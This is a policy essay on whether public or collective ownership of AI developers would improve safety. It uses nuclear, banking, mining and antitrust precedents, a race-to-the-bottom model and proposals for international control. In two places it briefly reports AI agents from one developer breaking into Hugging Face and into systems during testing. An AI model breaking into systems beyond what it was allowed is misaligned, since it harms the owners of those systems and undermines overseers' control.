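Penalties also work less well against a public agency. When a regulator fines a city's water department, the money comes from the residents the regulator is trying to protect. A regulator can threaten to close a company, but it could hardly close the US Navy. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and then got Congress to exempt the dam. A private AI company can lobby for an exemption too, but a cabinet member might lobby for a public laboratory from inside the government.

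A public owner may also have what the economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint, meaning that it expects the state to cover its losses. This could make an AI laboratory safer, because it could delay a release without going bankrupt, but it could also make the laboratory careless, because nobody there would bear the losses from a mistake.

Clearer accounts can make an industry more reliable without a change of owner. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes Indian states that moved their power stations out of all-purpose electricity monopolies and into separate state-owned companies. Breakdowns and other forced outages at the coal-fired stations fell by 25%. Because each new company only generated electricity, the state could see what it cost and how well it ran. Similarly, if a public AI laboratory published its own accounts, it would be easier to notice managers moving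 money from safety testing to training.

In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky says privatisation could be a remedy but is "not the only solution". Governments could also give agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### What happened when reactors were sold

If the profit motive makes owners careless, strengthening it should make a dangerous plant less safe. American nuclear power provides a test. From the late 1990s, utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Before that, state regulators had set prices that let the utilities recover their costs. Nearly all the sellers already had private shareholders, so the sales and transfers changed how owners made money rather than moving reactors from public to private ownership.

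Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, measured how safety changed at the reactors that utilities had sold, then subtracted the change over the same period at reactors that utilities had kept. This removes improvements that the whole industry shared. For example, if fires fell by five at the sold reactors and by three at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer fires.

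Hausman's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), has data on 103 reactors. After a sale, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46%, and serious enforcement actions by 35%. The reactors also produced more electricity, which created more opportunities for accidents and violations. For a given level of output, the falls were 28%, 54% and 42%. All these estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

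Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor often has to shut down, and it earns nothing while shut. The thesis gives running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for a nuclear plant and 4.05 cents for a fossil-fuel steam plant. If the fossil-fuel plant's cost sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 each day it is shut. Under the old system, a utility could pass much of this loss on to its customers.

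Researchers disagree about how much safer the reactors became, if at all. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. Neither side reports that the reactors became more dangerous.

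Results from other countries are mixed. Benson examined reactors around the world and found that market reforms coincided with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada but little or no gain elsewhere. Reliability here means the share of time a reactor can run, which is related to safety but not the same. American reactors were available 92% of the time from 2009 to 2018, compared with 73% in France, where the state owned most of the operating company. France had once done better, and researchers credited its standard designs and its single national operator, which could pass on lessons from one plant to the next. A single public owner of several AI laboratories could share news of failures among them in the same way.

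In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warns that nobody can directly measure the most important risk, that of a catastrophe. Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a dangerous reactor running and earning money.

AI developers are often in that position now. An AI agent that deletes customers' files will lose its developer business, so the developer should have a financial reason to fix it. But a model that helps someone plan an attack can keep serving millions of paying customers. If a regulator could suspend the model, misuse would also cost the developer money, whoever owned the company.

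### Savings banks that belong to their customers

The best evidence for customer ownership comes from American thrifts, savings institutions that lend mainly to home buyers. Depositors own some thrifts, called mutuals, and shareholders own others.

Shareholders have more to gain from a gamble. Suppose a thrift has $95 in deposits and $5 of its owners' money, and it can choose between a safe loan that earns $1 and a risky one that is equally likely to gain or lose $15. If the risky loan succeeds, the shareholders gain $15, but if it fails, they lose only their $5 and the government's deposit insurance covers the other $10. On average, the shareholders gain $5 from the risky loan and the insurer loses $5. The shareholders would therefore prefer the risky loan, although it creates no value overall.

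*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) compared mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts between 1982 and 1988, when many thrifts were failing. Profits varied more at the shareholder-owned thrifts, and mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership then put more money into risky assets. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) followed two thrifts that had been similar until 1983. One converted, adopted a riskier strategy and failed, but still paid its controlling shareholders large sums. However, thrifts chose whether to convert, so managers who already wanted to take risks may have been the most likely to convert. Not all studies comparing thrifts before and after conversion have found a significant change.

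The pattern was similar in the later US housing crisis. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) covers 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3% of the mutuals failed, compared with 11.5% of those with shareholders. Mutuals had also increased their risk less during the boom, particularly in loans to property developers, the only kind of lending that predicted failure.

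Mutuals also tend to hold more capital, and such differences explain part of this gap. After adjusting for them and for local economic conditions, Balla and colleagues estimated that turning every mutual into a shareholder-owned thrift would raise an average thrift's risk of failure from about 2.5% to 4.4%. The adjusted gap was not statistically significant among thrifts under one of the two main federal supervisors. The adjustment may also hide some of the benefit of mutual ownership, because lending less to developers was one way mutuals stayed safe.

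The mutuals' caution came mostly from their managers' incentives and had little to do with democracy. Balla and colleagues explain that depositors typically don't vote, or let the managers vote on their behalf. The managers therefore face little pressure to raise profits, and they would lose their jobs if the thrift failed. Economists have long complained that this weak oversight protects lazy and overpaid managers, but it also makes managers careful. An AI cooperative with keen members might be less cautious, because its members would press for a better product.

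Depositors and AI users also have different incentives. A thrift depositor mostly wants the money back and gains little if the thrift makes a fortune. An AI user benefits each time the model becomes more capable, and shares the risk of a catastrophe with everyone who isn't a member. The shareholders of an AI company, however, resemble those of a thrift. They keep the profit from an early release, but a disaster could cost far more than they have invested.

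Although mutuals are safer, they grow slowly because they have traditionally been able to raise capital only by retaining their profits. A frontier AI developer could hardly have financed itself that way.

### Why China's state mines were safer

In Chinese coal mining, state ownership seems to have been safer. More than 6,000 miners died in 2003, according to official figures. In the early 2000s, small township and village mines produced roughly a third of the country's coal but accounted for about two-thirds of the deaths, so their death rate per tonne was about four times that of the other mines, most of which belonged to the state.

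The state mines were also larger and had better equipment and training, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of ownership. But owners of small mines often hid deaths, so the true gap may have been wider. Mines with the same kind of owner could differ greatly. In the city of Huaibei, one state-owned mine organised its workforce around safety and another around cutting costs.

Many of the small mines were legally the collective property of a township or village, whose leaders leased them to private operators, so they were not a clear case of private ownership either. The miners and their neighbours had little control over these mines. Local officials who were supposed to enforce safety rules wanted the revenue, and some had invested in the mines themselves. In 2005 the central government ordered officials to give up such stakes, and thousands of officials and managers of state companies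 admitted having them.

State mines had a similar problem with their regulators. In 2017, the economists Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie found that coal mine deaths rose when the central government handed safety regulation to the provinces, where officials and mine managers could more easily collude.

China later closed thousands of small mines, brought in more machinery and tightened inspections. By 2018, the official number of deaths had fallen to 333. The share of state mines grew over the same period, so it is hard to say how much that contributed to the decline. Chinese miners also lacked the independent unions that may have reduced deaths in American mines.

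### The commission that promoted and policed nuclear power

The United States once made a single public body the owner, promoter and regulator of a dangerous technology. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a government monopoly over nuclear technology. The government owned all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors, but the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) then had to make nuclear weapons, encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. The AEC put weapons and promotion first. It offered companies free research and waived their fuel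 charges for seven years. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, warned that unnecessary regulation could destroy the industry before it was established.

The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of utilities asked to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of safety experts said it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC approved construction anyway and at first kept the panel's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the panel to publish its reports on reactor applications. Unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of its fuel melted, although no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

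In 1961 the AEC tried to solve the problem internally by moving its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and giving them their own director. But the director still reported to the same five commissioners, who also wanted the industry to grow. A decade later, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work, and public hearings revealed that some of the AEC's experts shared those doubts.

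In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), which ended mandatory public ownership of nuclear fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), he called it the most significant change to atomic energy law in ten years. The government gave up ownership but kept control, because the act preserved the power of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to regulate the fuel. The AEC's conflict of interest also continued, since it still had to promote the industry.

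Congress finally divided the agency in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate energy research agency began work in January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulators.

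The split also left out the government's own bomb factories. The Department of Energy took them over and largely regulated its own safety there. In 1989, federal agents searched one of these plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, for evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor that ran it pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged nobody at the department. Cleaning up the department's old nuclear sites will cost an estimated $500 billion or more. Secrecy and the urgency of the Cold War made the damage worse, and a government that took over frontier AI for national security would probably operate with similar secrecy and urgency.

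### Separating the owner from the regulator

A public owner of AI would therefore need a regulator outside its control at least as much as a private owner does. The regulator should have no share in the AI companies' income and no duty to promote the industry. It should be able to inspect a model and suspend it without permission from the officials who vote the public's shares.

Senator Sanders's two bills would keep the owner and the regulator in separate bodies. But the president could probably dismiss the leaders of both, and voters would receive payments from the companies being regulated. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created to end the AEC's conflict of interest, is open to political pressure. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without accusing him of misconduct.

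Instead of fining a public AI laboratory, the regulator could suspend its computing, publish its violations, or bar the responsible managers from running another AI project.

The law could also let ordinary people act when the regulator will not. The Clean Air Act allows citizens to sue polluters, including federal agencies, and to sue the Environmental Protection Agency when it fails to do something the law requires. A similar law for AI would let a resident or an employee sue a publicly owned developer to enforce a safeguard, even if every official wanted to ignore the breach. They would still need evidence, which is much harder to get about a private test of an unreleased model than about emissions from a smokestack.

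## What could a collective do about developers it does not own?

A publicly owned AI developer that holds back a model may not make people much safer if a rival soon releases a similar one, even if the developer has an independent regulator, good auditors and citizens ready to sue. Anthropic cited this problem when it dropped its unconditional safety promise.

### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing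 a disaster.

Teams in the model also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing to a rival. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers race at enmity 1. Each one's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and the race is worth 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, to that developer. The other developer now has a reason to cut its safety too.

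The developers stop cutting safety at 0.5. A further cut of 0.01 would raise a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, and each win is worth 0.5, so the developer would gain 0.005. But the cut would also raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it would lose the same amount. At 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and the race is worth only 0.25 to each developer.

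With three developers, each would win only a third of the time anyway, so each has less to lose by cutting corners. Safety falls to a third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. For n developers with enmity e and capabilities between 0 and µ, safety settles at µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. A large µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

### What one careful developer achieves

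If one of the two developers insists on complete safety and the other takes no precautions, the reckless one always wins and disaster is certain, so the careful developer's precautions achieve nothing.

By contrast, if a rival that fears disaster believes the careful developer's promise, its own best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. So the model only partly supports the claim that caution by one company is pointless. But once the rival has settled on 0.82, the careful developer is tempted to break its promise, because cutting its own safety to 0.7 would raise the value of the race to itself from 0.33 to 0.43. A company that can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes will struggle to convince anyone that it will keep its promise. A collective could make a more believable promise by requiring a vote of all its members to weaken the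 policy.

### If one owner held both

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams but do not consider teams with a common owner. Under their rules, somebody who owned both developers would not mind which one won, so they would gain nothing by cutting the safety of either. If a third developer stayed outside, the owner would cut safety to avoid losing to it. The owner's two developers would settle at a safety level of about 0.56 and the outsider at about 0.45.

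| Who is racing | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two separately owned developers | 50% |
| Two developers with one owner | 0% |
| Three separately owned developers | 67% |
| Two developers with one owner, and one outsider | About 49% |

Common ownership helps more when the outsider is well behind. If everyone knows how capable everyone else is, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. Suppose enmity is 1 and three developers have capabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.50. Under separate owners, the leader's safety level is only 0.05. If the top two have the same owner, only the lead over the third matters, and the safety level rises to 0.30. American developers often release comparable models within weeks of one another, while the best Chinese models are some months behind. A single owner of the American developers could spend months on tests that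 each company alone might feel it had to skip. This is the best safety argument for owning all of them, though the example still leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

In the model, publishing information about capabilities can increase risk. In the two-developer example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the developers know each other's capabilities, because a developer that sees a rival close behind takes more chances. A collective might therefore publish failures of its safeguards but show an unreleased AI model's capability scores only to its auditors.

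These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a second-best AI could still help somebody make a weapon. The model also assumes that every developer sees the danger equally clearly. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible will behave like the reckless rival, no matter how much it would hate a disaster.

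### The clause that forbids coordination

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would partly create this common owner by giving one commission half of every large American developer. If a company's managers weighed the interests of all their shareholders, losing the race would matter less to them than it does now, because the public fund that owned half of their company would also collect half of the winner's gains. This amounts to an enmity of 0.5. In a race between three such companies with no outsiders, the chance of disaster would then fall from 67% to 33%.

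However, the bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies "in any manner that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct, according to the U.S. Senate text. Suppose the commission wanted two companies to hold back their new models until both had passed the same test. A release date is competitive conduct on any ordinary reading, so voting for the delay at both companies would probably break the rule. The commission could delay only one company's model, but the other company would then take its customers.

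The commission would have more freedom to require the same outside audits everywhere, since an audit doesn't set a company's release date. A company could still complain that the audits slowed everyone down together. The bill does not define competitive conduct, and one of the fund's goals is fair competition among AI companies. Congress could add an exception for safety rules that the commission adopts in public and an independent regulator approves.

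The clause has a good purpose, because an owner that can stop its companies from cutting safety to beat each other can also stop them from competing on price. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* warns that government stakes in seven big AI companies would make them largely act together instead of competing. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu argued in 2018 that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same investment funds owned shares in rival airlines, though other economists dispute this.

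### Would a joint delay be lawful?

Developers could also agree to slow down without changing who owns them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises an essay published on 12 September 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed doing this in three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. For instance, a model able to break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before development continued. Third, other countries, including undemocratic ones, would join, with international inspections.

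The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly backed Amodei the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic and the other three companies in a California federal court on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

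According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, the subscribers argue that competitors are not allowed to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. They will have to prove that an agreement existed, and a day of supportive public statements may not be enough. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The statement is evidence that the problem Armstrong and colleagues described exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the developers conspired to solve it.

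A real agreement would carry more legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors that only limits output as illegal, without asking whether it did any good. They judge other collaborations by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's rule against bidding on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who defended an agreement to delay their models on safety grounds would be making a very similar argument.

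Holland & Knight thinks courts would view companies more favorably if they funded safety research together while each chose its own schedule, but those companies would still be racing one another. Developers can probably also legally warn one another about attacks and flaws. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the agencies' statement doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or on release dates.

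Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects them of wanting to keep out smaller rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though they would welcome guidance from the agencies. One cited industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the government should instead regulate AI in advance, since the developers had shown they lack the incentive to keep it safe.

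In 1984 the Supreme Court held that, under antitrust law, a company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, because the two are one business. A state that owned two developers outright could therefore probably order both to wait. If it owned only half the shares in each, the answer would be unclear. Two separate AI cooperatives that agreed on a delay would face the same law as OpenAI and Google, because the partial exemption that Congress gave farmers' cooperatives in 1922 does not cover them.

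American law exempts unions from much of antitrust law, so researchers at several developers could in principle join the same union and refuse unsafe work at all of them at once. The exemption is strongest for disputes about pay and working conditions, and a strike purely over a release date might fall outside it. No such union exists yet, but it would be one of the few bottom-up ways to slow several companies together.

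### Developers abroad

Even a lawful delay in the United States would not bind anyone in China. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and people around the world have copies of them.

The Chinese developers' lag limits how long an American owner could halt development without falling behind. If they are six months behind and keep going, a nine-month halt to American development would put them three months ahead. Delaying only the release would sacrifice less, because the developer would lose sales but could keep improving the model in private. The delay might also slow some rivals, which train their models on the outputs of American ones and would have nothing new to copy. But a collective worried about what happens inside laboratories, such as OpenAI's July break-in, would need to halt development as well.

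Sanders's bill has rules to stop American companies from escaping abroad. If a foreign company bought substantially all of a covered American company, and the American company's shareholders ended up owning more than half of the buyer, the tax code would treat the buyer as American. It would do the same if the managers stayed mainly in the United States and so did at least a quarter of the staff, pay, assets or income. A buyer with substantial business in its own country would be exempt from this rule. These rules would not stop engineers from resigning and joining a laboratory in another country.

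### The plan to own the bomb

The United States considered a much bolder answer to foreign rivals in 1946. That January, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the secretary of state asked a committee chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. One was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

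The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspecting reactors would not be enough to hold countries to a promise not to build bombs. Uranium passes through nearly the same mines and plants whether it ends up in a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. They would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, and few good scientists would want a career policing other people's work. Each government would still own the means to make a bomb and would suspect its neighbours of preparing one.

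The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do the dangerous research. Countries could do safer work under licence. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant in national hands would then be a violation regardless of its stated purpose, and it is far easier to establish that a country has such a facility than what it intends to do with it. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on their own territory.

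The reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Training a model to design medicines can look much like training one to design poisons. If an international body owned all the largest data centres, inspectors would only have to find an unauthorised one, not work out what it was doing. The body's own researchers would also stay expert enough to recognise a danger. But if a country copied the weights of a finished model, nothing would be missing to reveal it, and better training methods might allow such models to be trained in smaller, better hidden data centres.

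President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying all bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto or to let a foreign body own and inspect its industry. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

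Historians disagree about whether the original version would have done better, but it seems unlikely because Stalin already had a bomb programme well under way. A similar plan for AI would face the same argument about who disarms first, because China would have little reason to accept controls that froze an American lead.

Inspection has since worked better than the report predicted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites in most of the world, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But the agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so the report's doubts had some basis.

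The authority would have been top-down. Governments would have created it and chosen its leaders, and the public would have had no vote. It would also have both promoted and policed atomic energy, a conflict that later undermined the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose first chairman was Lilienthal.

### Why should Americans own it?

Sanders's fund would belong only to Americans. The economist Cecilia Rikap objects to this in *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (Jacobin, 2026). Companies trained their models on writing, art and code from all over the world, and scientists in many countries developed the underlying methods, partly at public expense. Rikap calls Sanders's plan a "nationalist trap" and thinks any such fund should belong to the world's people. O'Neill and colleagues add that AI depends heavily on data workers with insecure jobs in poorer countries, while a few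 companies in rich countries keep most of the value.

Rikap also argues that ownership would not bring control. Musk owns 42% of SpaceX, but special shares give him 80% to 85% of the votes, and Rikap expects him to stay in charge under Sanders's plan. The bill partly addresses this by giving the fund half of every class of share, which would reduce Musk's share of the votes to between 40% and 42.5%. He would still be by far the largest private shareholder, but the fund would need only one ally to outvote him.

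Rikap's other target is the cloud business. Developers depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing and customers, so she thinks buying stakes in AI start-ups would miss the companies with the real power. The bill covers AI data centres and chips as well as models, so it would also reach much of the cloud business, but it would not give anyone outside the United States a vote.

Rikap would accept an AI wealth fund only as part of a wider international strategy, with public institutions independent of both companies and individual governments. This is a strong argument about fairness, and it also fits the safety problem, because a pandemic would not stop at the border of the country that owned the model. But an institution would need the power to compel a company in California or Hangzhou, and at present only governments have that power. Governments would have to create the institution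 and then abide by its decisions.

### A global assembly chosen by lot

One Project, the group that campaigns for citizen panels, has proposed an institution of roughly this kind, the Global AI Assembly, or GAIA. Citizens' assemblies would decide which risks are unacceptable and what AI should be for. A technical body, staffed by experts and answerable to the assemblies, would turn those decisions into standards. One Project models GAIA on the IAEA and wants to prevent any one powerful country from blocking its decisions. Cities and states would hold their own assemblies on local matters such as data centres.

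GAIA would rely on six kinds of enforcement, most of them controlled by existing governments and institutions. It would have no police or inspectors with powers of arrest.

| Method | Who would use it | What it could do about an outside developer |
|---|---|---|
| Control of advanced chips | The few states in the supply chain | Slow its next training run, but not recall a published model |
| Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act | Governments | Restrict what it sells in their markets |
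| Public shareholding | Public funds | Nothing, unless it sells them shares or a government can tax it in stock |
| Taxes and conditions on subsidies | Governments | Raise its costs where it does business |
| Lawsuits | Anyone with a legal claim | Win damages or an order, usually after the harm |
| Local agreements and building bans | Towns and cities | Keep its data centres out of one place |

One Project argues that GAIA could work without China, because a few democratic states control the supply of advanced chips and already cooperate on export controls. Those controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but have left them only months behind. One Project also correctly says that the IAEA did not need Soviet agreement on every point, but the Soviet Union was a founding member and worked with the United States on the treaty that made inspections compulsory for most countries. This suggests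 that GAIA would need China more than One Project admits.

Leaving China out would also weaken GAIA's claim to represent the world. In a random sample of 1,000 people worldwide, about 170 would live in China and about 40 in the United States.

GAIA is the most bottom-up of these international plans in how it makes rules, since ordinary people would set the limits, but its enforcement would be less bottom-up. Citizens can start a lawsuit or a local ballot themselves, but those methods are weak against a foreign developer. Only a handful of governments can use the strongest method, withholding chips, and they could water down the assembly's decisions, as France did with its climate convention's proposals. A treaty could commit these governments in advance, for example by cutting off chips to any member that ignored a limit. The United States would have to sign it, because American companies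 design most of the chips.
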